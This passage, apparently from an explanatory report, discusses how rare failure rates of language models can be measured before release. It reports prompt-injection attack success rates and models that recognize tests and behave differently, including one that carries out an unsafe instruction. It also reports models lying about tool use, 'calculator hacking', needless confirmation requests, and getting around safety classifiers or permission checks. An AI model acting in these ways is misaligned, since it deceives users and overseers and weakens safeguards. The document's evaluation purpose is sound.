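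The proof's value also depends on the rule for what counts as harmful. In these experiments, a response was harmful if it contained any of three keywords, so a refusal that mentioned one would have counted. The bound also depends on the model's settings. Making the choice of words less random lowered the Llama bound from 0.4 in a million to less than one in a quintillion.

Clearing a model for release would require an upper bound on the elicitation probability, so the search must also add up the probabilities of safe responses. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) do this in *BEAVER* by always exploring the most probable unfinished response next. If the search has confirmed that 70% of the total probability is safe and 0.1% is harmful, the elicitation probability is between 0.1% and 30%, because the unresolved 29.9% could also be harmful.

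To show that the elicitation probability is below 0.1%, the search would have to find safe responses that together account for more than 99.9% of the probability. This may be feasible for short answers, but the number of possible responses grows enormously with length. Even if every token in a 200-token response had a probability of 90%, the whole response would have a probability of less than one in a billion. Wadhwa and colleagues tested their method on leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic text. With it, they proved that up to 7.6 times as many prompts were risky as they did with a sampling-based method on the same budget.

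### Access, guarantees and the models tested

| Method | Access needed | What it provides | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Responses only | Bounds for each prompt at a stated confidence level | Small open models; some Claude models |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | The model's weights | An estimate that is correct on average | Small open models |
| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | The model's internal activations | An estimate that is correct on average | Small open models |
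| Stepwise estimates (Eshra and colleagues) | Responses only | An estimate for artificial prompts | Ten open models; GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for response length only |
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or many responses per prompt | A forecast with no guarantee | Claude 3 and 3.5 models |
| Adding up harmful responses (Nazeri and colleagues) | Token probabilities and internal activations | A certain lower bound for one prompt | Small open models |
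| Adding up safe and harmful responses (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Token probabilities | Certain lower and upper bounds for one prompt | Open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters |

The access requirements mainly restrict outside testers, since a developer has full access to its own model. For developers, the lack of evidence from frontier models is a bigger obstacle. Only the forecasts have been tried on harmful answers from leading commercial models, and those models are now several generations old. Angell and colleagues tested only single responses from models that don't reason before answering. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens first, which would make importance weights less stable and a complete search of the tree even less practical.

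Measuring individual prompts precisely also doesn't reduce the number of prompts that a guaranteed bound requires. Even if an evaluator proved that each of 300 random prompts had an elicitation probability below one in a million, the upper bound on the overall failure rate would still be about 1%, because the model might fail every time on prompts that the test missed. A much lower bound requires more prompts or an assumption about the untested ones, such as the straight line that Jones and colleagues use.

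Importance sampling can reduce the number of prompts evaluators need if they apply it to the prompts themselves. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) samples more heavily from the kinds of questions a model tends to get wrong, then corrects for the uneven selection. For models with error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, its standard errors were about 1% of the estimated rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also treats the prompt as random, but estimates how often a particular token will be the model's most likely next token. Correcting for uneven selection requires knowing how probable each prompt was under the original distribution. Evaluators know this when they generate the prompts themselves, but have to estimate it for requests from real users.

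## Whether test prompts match real use

A bound on a failure rate applies only to the population that the test cases came from, however many cases there are. In a test of Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's automated attacker hid malicious instructions in material that the model read during coding work. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and Anthropic reports that 2.68% of them succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and 90.93% of its attempts in the same scenarios succeeded. More attempts by the first attacker would have measured its own success rate more precisely, but would not have shown how often the stronger attacker would succeed.

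Real use can differ from a test because ordinary users ask for a different mix of things, some people search for weaknesses, or the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

### The mix of ordinary requests

A model's overall failure rate is an average of its rates on different kinds of request, weighted by how common each kind is:

overall rate = sum of (share of requests × failure rate)

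On a benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks, Anthropic found that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5 in 0.2% of coding tasks, 4.0% of tasks with other tools and 24.4% of tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen. The benchmark's average was 7.1%. Under the same attacks, the same model would average about 1% at a company whose tasks were 90% coding, 8% other tools and 2% computer use, and about 20% at one whose tasks were 10% coding, 10% other tools and 80% computer use.

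A developer that knows how common each kind of task is in real use can reweight its test results to match, but the precision then depends on how many cases it tested of the kinds that matter most. If a model passed all 300 test cases but only 15 involved computer use, the upper bound on the failure rate for computer use alone is 18%. Reweighting also can't correct for differences within a category, such as longer conversations or vaguer requests, unless the developer has recorded them.

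### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which takes the mix of requests directly from real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe these steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing account links and identifying details.
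2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehavior, and count the known kinds with a fixed automatic grader.
5. Use the resulting rates as forecasts.
6. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content, invented tool results and false claims to have finished a task.

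They compared the method with OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine kinds of prohibited content, which gave 27 comparisons over three model changes. In 13 of them, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

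Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts concerned extremism. No model failed on those prompts, so the models tied and the prompts couldn't predict a direction. Excluding these three comparisons leaves ten, of which the simulation was right in nine and the challenging prompts in seven. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. The simulation still did better, but the gap is smaller than 12 against 7 suggests.

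The predicted rates were also often reasonably close to the real ones, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehavior are more than 100 times as common as others, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

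### Where the forecasts failed

The simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its error was lower for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior but slightly higher on average. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time (p = 0.66).

These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses:

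| Behavior | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate of this behavior was too low by a factor of 21. In 200,000 conversations, the real rate would produce about 70 cases and the forecast rate about three, so chance can't explain the difference.

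Williams and colleagues looked for the cause by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT system. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that its separate software for generating responses was the main cause, and says it has since fixed the problem.

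Tool use is harder to reproduce, because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation. In a separate test on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, another language model simulated the tools' responses. When the simulating model had access to the original session, the code, and records of past tool use, a model asked to identify the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

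Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation did better when rates changed a lot. It beat the assumption of no change in 8 of 11 such cases, but in only 3 of the 9 where rates changed little. But a developer doesn't know before release which group a behavior will fall into. Assuming no change will also naturally do poorly if the comparison includes only rates that changed.

The team filed its first forecasts on March 6, before GPT-5.4's release, and they did not clearly beat either unchanged rates (p = 0.64) or the challenging prompts (p = 0.13). After the release, the team improved its software and filed new forecasts before looking at the real rates. It later corrected errors in the figures for both comparison methods. The final forecasts beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but the team says this result should not count as confirmation.

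The sample also excluded business accounts, developers using the API, conversations with attached files, temporary chats and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People with something to hide may be more common in some of those groups. Replayed conversations also can't show how users will adapt to a new model. Learning that requires real use, for instance in a limited release.

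### How rare a failure the method can detect

The researchers also checked whether GPT-5.4 had introduced any new kind of misaligned behavior in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more. They derived this limit as follows:

- The audit covers about 700,000 conversations.
- It is certain to notice any new kind that occurs at least ten times.
- There are at most ten new kinds, and the total chance of missing any of them should be at most 5%, or 0.5% for each.

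A kind of failure expected to occur about 20 times has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives 0.00286%.

The audit found no new kind of misbehavior, but it examined real conversations after the release. Under the same assumptions, a simulation with 200,000 conversations before release would have a limit of about 0.01%. The assumption that the audit detects everything that occurs ten times also has little support. The main evidence for it is that the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behavior was fairly common.

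A failure just below the 0.003% limit would still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion responses. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. Extreme-value forecasts can estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in the sample, but they also assume that the test and real prompts come from the same population.

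Outside testers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried 100,000 public ones from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In 63.9% of comparisons, tests on the public conversations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less. Public conversations are therefore useful for a rough audit, but not for showing that a model's rate of misbehavior is below a strict limit.

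Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found much larger errors for behaviors related to tools and multi-step work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. They also give a detection limit of about 0.003%, but they define it as the rate at which 100,000 conversations have a 95% chance of containing at least one example. By that weaker standard, the limit for 700,000 conversations would be about 0.0004%.

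### Kinds of failure nobody has seen yet

A list of known failures can look complete because the missing ones haven't occurred in the sample. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that unseen types are "easily mistaken for nonexistent types". Software testers estimate the chance that the next input will produce new program behavior by dividing the number of kinds of behavior seen exactly once by the number of inputs tested. The same calculation works for kinds of failure. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that I. J. Good published this method, called the Good-Turing estimate, in 1953 after working with Alan Turing on code breaking at Bletchley Park.

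Suppose testers grade 100,000 randomly chosen responses and find 60 failures of 12 kinds. Four of these kinds occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next response will contain a new kind of failure is 4/100,000, or 0.004%. At a million responses a day, that would be about 40 failures a day of kinds the testers did not find.

To see why this works, suppose we remove one response at random. It contains a kind of failure absent from the other 99,999 only if it is one of the four, which has a probability of 4/100,000. The next response a user receives has almost the same probability of containing a kind of failure absent from the test responses.

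The estimate can be far from the truth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a general guarantee that, with n cases and 95% confidence, the error is at most:

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(80)/n)

For 100,000 cases this is 1.6 percentage points, about 400 times the estimate in the example. The guarantee covers every possible distribution, so the actual error is usually much smaller, but the guarantee can't support a claim that unseen failures are below 0.01%.

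If no kind of failure occurred exactly once, the estimate is zero, but the list may still be incomplete. If there were no failures at all, the rule of three is a better guide. For 100,000 cases, it gives an upper bound of 0.003% on the combined rate of all kinds of failure that the grader would recognize.

The estimate also depends on how testers define a kind of failure. If the four single failures were the same trick in different words, they would form one kind seen four times, and the estimate would fall from 0.004% to zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) also describes how counting paraphrases separately makes the unseen part look larger. Testers should therefore define the kinds before they count.

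The test cases must be drawn at random from real use, so failures that a red team found by searching don't qualify. Like any failure rate, the estimate also doesn't measure how severe the failures are.

Testers can apply the same idea to requests instead of failures. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends it to estimate how much of a system's use falls into situations with too few examples in the data. A developer could use this to estimate, before grading any responses, how much of its traffic the test barely covers.

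### People who search for weaknesses

Someone who wants to misuse a model can try again after a refusal, so the model's failure rate per attempt understates their chance of success. If attempts are independent and the model fails 0.5% of the time, an attacker has a 7.2% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts and a 39% chance within 100.

Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart built the benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks from entries in public competitions. They chose attacks that worked against many models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported these success rates:

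| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

An attacker who fails 99.4% of the time against Fable 5 therefore has about a one-in-fifteen chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. In a later report, the success rates within 15 attempts were 83.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 7.1% for Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% for Opus 5.5.

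Assuming that attack attempts are independent gives only a rough estimate of how often repeated attempts succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded against the older Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been about 38% and 99%. Attacks probably failed nearly every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. Testers therefore need to measure success over the number of attempts they care about instead of calculating it from a single-attempt rate.

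Attackers also don't spread their efforts across tasks as ordinary users do. An attacker who knows that Haiku 5.5 is weakest when it operates a computer will target it there, where a set of 15 attempts succeeds about a quarter of the time. For a claim about attackers, the success rate on the task where the model is weakest, among those they can reach, is more relevant than the average over all tasks.

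Failure rates also depend on the type of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by an automated attacker but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in material from tools. The article notes that the probability of a real breach also depends on how often people attack and what the system lets them do.

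A test can be too easy or too hard compared with real attacks. Anthropic warns that a fixed list of known attacks can give a false sense of security, since a new approach may still work. The test in which an attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 was too hard, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and they risk detection each time they try. Neither 2.68% nor 90.93% is an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

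### Models that recognize a test

Even a perfectly chosen set of requests can give a misleading result if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records into tests and real use. Each model's score was the chance that it ranked a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest.

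Traditional tests can be even easier to recognize. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

If a model behaved safely whenever it recognized a test, the cases it recognized would provide no evidence about real use. Suppose it recognizes 297 of 300 cases and passes them all. Only the other three show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If it passes those too, the upper bound on its failure rate is 63%, instead of the 1% that the full 300 seem to support. With 10,000 cases and the same recognition rate, the bound would be about 3%.

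That is the worst case, since a model may recognize a test without behaving differently. The evidence on how much recognition changes behavior is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. But the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, and *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but that the test probably called for following the operator's instruction. It then carried out the unsafe instruction.

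Experiments that change a model's internal signals give more direct evidence. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing signs of test recognition modestly increased some kinds of misbehavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the size and direction of such effects varied between models. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior. A test may therefore make a model look safer than it is, but developers can't assume that this always happens.

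Reading a model's reasoning catches only some of the cases in which the model recognizes a test. Anthropic examined the internal activity of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 and found signs of test recognition that never appeared in the model's writing. In some of those cases the model behaved well, and in others it complied with a request that it apparently recognized as a test of whether it would refuse.

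Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that a conversation is a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real ones. This result comes from OpenAI models and OpenAI traffic. Li and colleagues found that conversations still carried traces of the model that originally wrote them, even after another model regenerated up to nine of the last messages. The method may therefore be less realistic when a developer replays another company's conversations.

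Replay also can't produce dangerous situations that hardly ever occur in ordinary use. Testers have to invent those, and models often recognize them as tests. Anthropic omitted the full results of one such test, which included scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, from its report on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model's responses often described the scenarios as looking like tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess another model's alignment for the same reason. More scenarios of the same recognizable kind would not have helped in either case.

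## Setting the tolerable rate, and what to do when testing cannot reach it

An upper bound on a model's failure rate supports a release only if it is below the tolerable rate. The tolerable rate depends on how many people will use the model, how bad a failure would be, and how often other safeguards would stop a failure from hurting anyone, so test results can't determine it.

### From accepted harm to a tolerable rate

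A decision-maker can start from the number of harmful events it would accept in a year and work backwards:

tolerable rate = accepted events per year / (relevant requests per year × share of failures that other safeguards miss × share of those that cause harm)

In an invented example, a model handles 100 million conversations a day, and one in 50,000 includes a request for help breaking into someone's computer. That makes 2,000 such requests a day, or 730,000 a year. A filter stops 90% of the harmful responses, and one in 100 of the rest leads to a break-in that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The expected number of break-ins a year is therefore 730 (730,000 × 0.1 × 0.01) times the model's failure rate. If the decision-maker accepts one break-in a year in return for the model's benefits, the tolerable failure rate is 1/730, or about 0.14%.

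Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the answer depends on each:

| Assumptions | Tolerable rate | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.14% | about 2,190 |
| The filter stops only half of the harmful responses | 0.027% | about 10,900 |
| Ten times as many people use the model | 0.014% | about 21,900 |
| One break-in per century is acceptable | 0.0014% | about 219,000 |

The filter's 90% is probably the easiest figure to get wrong. A disguised request that gets past the model's own refusals may also produce a response that the filter doesn't recognize. If the filter stops 90% of harmful responses in general but only half of those this model produces, the second row applies, and a test with 2,190 cases is five times too small. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) similarly argue in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that nobody can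 estimate how well a self-driving car's safety monitor works without considering the particular car it monitors.

The developer can avoid this assumption by testing the model and the filter together and counting only harmful responses that reach the user. The tolerable rate for the combination is 0.014%, so the test needs about 21,900 clean cases, ten times as many as for the model alone. The larger test seems worth running when the prompts are available.

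The remaining inputs are partly guesswork. If the number of harmful requests, the filter's miss rate and the share of failures that cause harm could each be wrong by a factor of three, the tolerable rate could be wrong by a factor of 27. A cautious developer would use the pessimistic end of each range and recalculate the tolerable rate when use of the model grows.

### Presumed unsafe or presumed safe

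Suppose the developer in this example has only 300 independent test cases, and the model fails one of them. The observed failure rate is 0.33%, more than twice the limit of 0.14%, but a single failure could easily be chance. The verdict depends on what the developer presumes:

- **Unsafe until tests show otherwise.** The model needs an upper bound below 0.14%. Its upper bound is 1.6%, so it fails.
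- **Safe until tests show harm.** The developer blocks the model only if a result this bad would have less than a 5% chance at the limit. A model that fails exactly 0.14% of the time has a 34% chance of at least one failure in 300 cases, so the new model passes.

This test cannot satisfy the stricter rule, because even 300 cases with no failures give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. Under the lenient rule, the developer would block the model only if it failed at least three cases. A model that fails 0.5% of the time, nearly four times the limit, would have an 81% chance of passing.

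The presumption matters much less in a large test. With 100,000 independent cases, both rules would almost certainly reject a model with a 0.5% failure rate and pass one with a 0.05% rate. Only models close to the limit would get different verdicts.

It is reasonable to presume safety for changes that the developer can reverse before they do much damage, such as a new way of wording refusals. The presumption is hard to defend for failures that nobody can undo, because the people harmed bear the consequences of the missing evidence.

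OpenAI uses a mixture of the two. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, reports that OpenAI has treated models as dangerously capable when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own rules for the most serious risks, is more lenient at an earlier step. If a model's scores on automated capability tests stay below preset levels, an internal group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, may conclude that the model isn't dangerous and recommend no further action. The lower OpenAI sets those levels, the more cautious this rule is. Once a model counts as dangerous, the group must be confident that the safeguards are sufficient before it recommends a release.

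### No worse than the last model

When nobody can agree on a tolerable rate, a developer may require only that a new model be about as safe as the one it replaces. A non-inferiority test checks this. The new model passes only if the upper bound on how much its failure rate exceeds the old model's is below a set margin.

A wide margin can make the test almost meaningless. In the earlier comparison, the old model failed 20 of 1,000 prompts and the new one failed 32, with 18 failures in common. The observed increase is 1.2 percentage points, and its one-sided 95% upper bound is about 1.9 points. The new model therefore passes with a margin of two points, even though the same results are strong evidence that it is worse than the old one. Both conclusions are correct, because a two-point margin allows the old model's 2% failure rate to double.

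When failures are rare, the margin has to be small compared with the old model's failure rate, which makes the test very large. Suppose the old model fails 0.1% of the time and the developer accepts an increase of 0.05 percentage points. If the new model is exactly as safe as the old one, the test needs about 49,000 independent cases per model to give the new model an 80% chance of passing. Testing both models on the same prompts reduces this number if they tend to fail on the same ones.

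Small permitted increases in the failure rate also compound when each new model becomes the standard for the next. If each model may fail up to 25% more often than its predecessor, a series that starts at a failure rate of 0.1% could reach 0.31% after five releases and 0.93% after ten. Drug researchers call a similar drift "biocreep". Comparing every release with the same reference model would prevent it, as would adding an absolute limit on the failure rate.

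The result also depends on which earlier model the developer picks for comparison. In an automated test of misaligned behavior, Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. If the rule is that a new model must be no worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5.1 could therefore fail when compared with Opus 5 but pass when compared with either of the other two.

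Competitors can become the reference too. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions set no fixed minimum level of protection. If rivals weakened their safeguards several times, OpenAI could make a series of adjustments that each seemed minor but added up, as the margins do.

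### When the right verdict is "inconclusive"

A developer doesn't have to choose between passing and failing a model when the evidence supports neither. It can calculate a lower bound on the failure rate as well as an upper one, and use three verdicts:

1. If the upper bound is below the tolerable rate, the model passes.
2. If the lower bound is above the tolerable rate, the model fails.
3. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

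With 300 independent cases and a tolerable failure rate of 1%, a model passes if it has no failures and fails if it has seven or more. One to six failures is an inconclusive result, which a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would get 78% of the time.

More cases can resolve this kind of doubt if the developer uses a method that allows for extending the test, but they can't resolve doubts about whether the test measures the right thing. Anthropic met this problem when it tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive for two reasons, neither of which more cases would have fixed. The test appeared saturated, meaning that it was so easy that it no longer separated capable models from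 one another. The campaign's targets were also simulated, so the score didn't show whether the model could influence real people.

Without a rule for what happens next, an inconclusive verdict becomes a pass by default. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 with this question unresolved. OpenAI assumes that a model has crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out, but it can't apply that practice to harmful manipulation because it has not set definite tiers for that risk. If it had, the same score would presumably have counted as reaching the tier. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it.

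OpenAI's framework has a better procedure for safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group can recommend a release, ask for better safeguards or different release conditions, or request further evaluation. The framework sets no deadline for that evaluation, but a lack of confidence counts as a reason to wait.

### What developers' frameworks ask for

Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks makes a numerical failure rate a condition for release. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Staff are supposed to choose a measure of effectiveness and a minimum level for each safeguard, but the release rule doesn't set that level.

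The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, May 2026) requires the remaining risk to be within "acceptable levels", with a safety margin. It covers smaller disasters, including single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Both documents therefore set numerical thresholds for the severity of an event but not for its probability.

Anthropic also expressed its main conclusions about Mythos 5.1 in words. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. After disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic did report one relevant rate. Fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions from internal use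 showed the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launching other agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic didn't compare this rate with a limit.

Developers may also change their frameworks as models approach the thresholds. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to stop developing any model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework after concluding that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the "Critical" rating, the company's first. The rating describes what the model can do with the right tools and access, and has no direct connection to a failure rate.

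A numerical limit would let the developer calculate the necessary number of test cases in advance. It would also prevent the developer from quietly relaxing the standard after seeing the results, and let outsiders check whether the published evidence met it.

The objections are strongest for catastrophic risks. A limit on the probability of a biological attack would depend mostly on guesses about attackers, and quoting it to a decimal place would suggest knowledge that nobody has. Few companies want to announce how many deaths they would tolerate. A published limit on test failures would also give developers a reason to choose easy prompts.

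These objections are weaker for failures that developers can observe regularly. A company could state the highest rate at which harmful hacking advice may get past its model and filters combined, and describe the prompts that rate is based on. For weapons, it could keep relying mainly on evidence about capabilities and access, and admit that this evidence isn't a measured probability.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) has since set a more ambitious goal by calling for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about risk like those in other safety-critical industries. It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Even aviation, however, doesn't use testing to show that software meets its strictest limit.

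### Limits that testing can't reach

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of an aircraft type, which means a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours, which a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years to accumulate.

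Two papers from 1993 argued that nobody could justify strong confidence in such rates before an aircraft entered service: *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by Ricky Butler and George Finelli. As Bishop and colleagues summarize the argument, engineers couldn't convincingly show that complex software had no faults, and testing whether the remaining faults were rare enough would take too long to be practical.

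Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a feasible amount of testing adds almost nothing to what people believed beforehand. Suppose a new aircraft completes 10,000 test hours without a catastrophic failure. An aircraft at the limit of one failure in a billion hours would almost certainly do this, but an aircraft that is 1,000 times too dangerous, with one failure in a million hours, would also have a 99% chance of doing it. The test result therefore does little to show which kind of aircraft was tested.

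Western aviation authorities accept evidence that the manufacturer followed strict development practices, and don't ask for statistical proof that the software meets the limit. The British nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good development and for independent checks that include statistical testing. It can ask for statistical testing partly because a power plant has several layers of protection, so a single system doesn't usually need such a low failure rate.

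The best-known calculation for self-driving cars is in Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), which Zhao, Robu and colleagues use as their point of comparison in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a developer's cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than that. This would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour, more than 12 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

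*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025) quotes a debate about the 400-year figure from a mailing list for safety engineers. The software researcher Derek Jones called the figure silly, because 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in only 14 years. Strigini replied that the RAND study was about how to decide whether to allow mass use at all. Jones's fleet would already be in mass use, exposing its passengers and other road users to the risk that the test was meant to measure.

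Language models are easier to test than cars in one respect, because a large developer can run three million prompts without anyone having to drive. A limit of one in a million may therefore be achievable, but the prompts must be independent and realistic, and the grader must hardly ever make a mistake. A limit of one in a billion would require three billion such prompts.

### Adding what people knew before the test

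The RAND calculation uses only the miles driven, but no company puts a car on the road without earlier evidence that it is safe. A Bayesian calculation can include that evidence, although the result may then depend heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 100 million", and the calculation uses the least favorable prior consistent with them.

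Call the strict goal in that statement ε, and the prior confidence that the system meets it θ. The assessor wants to reach confidence c that the failure rate is no higher than a looser limit, p. If testing finds no failures, Zhao and colleagues prove that the least favorable prior has only two possible rates:

- with probability θ, the failure rate is exactly ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal
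- with probability 1 − θ, it is just above p, where an unsafe system is hardest to expose

For small rates, n clean cases multiply the odds in favor of the safe possibility by about e^(n(p − ε)). The number of clean cases needed is therefore:

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set the goal for self-driving cars at 100 times safer than human drivers. With 90% prior confidence in that goal, the odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. With only 10% prior confidence, it takes 476 million. The table also applies the formula to an AI model with a limit of one failure in a million and a goal of one in 100 million:

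| Prior confidence that the system meets the goal | Miles without a death | Clean cases for the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 750,000 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

With 50% prior confidence, the answer is almost the same as RAND's. With 95% prior confidence, the method requires no testing, because the assessor already has the confidence the test was supposed to provide. The 69 million miles only raise confidence from 90% to 95%. A developer that uses this method to shorten its test therefore has to defend the prior at least as carefully as the test.

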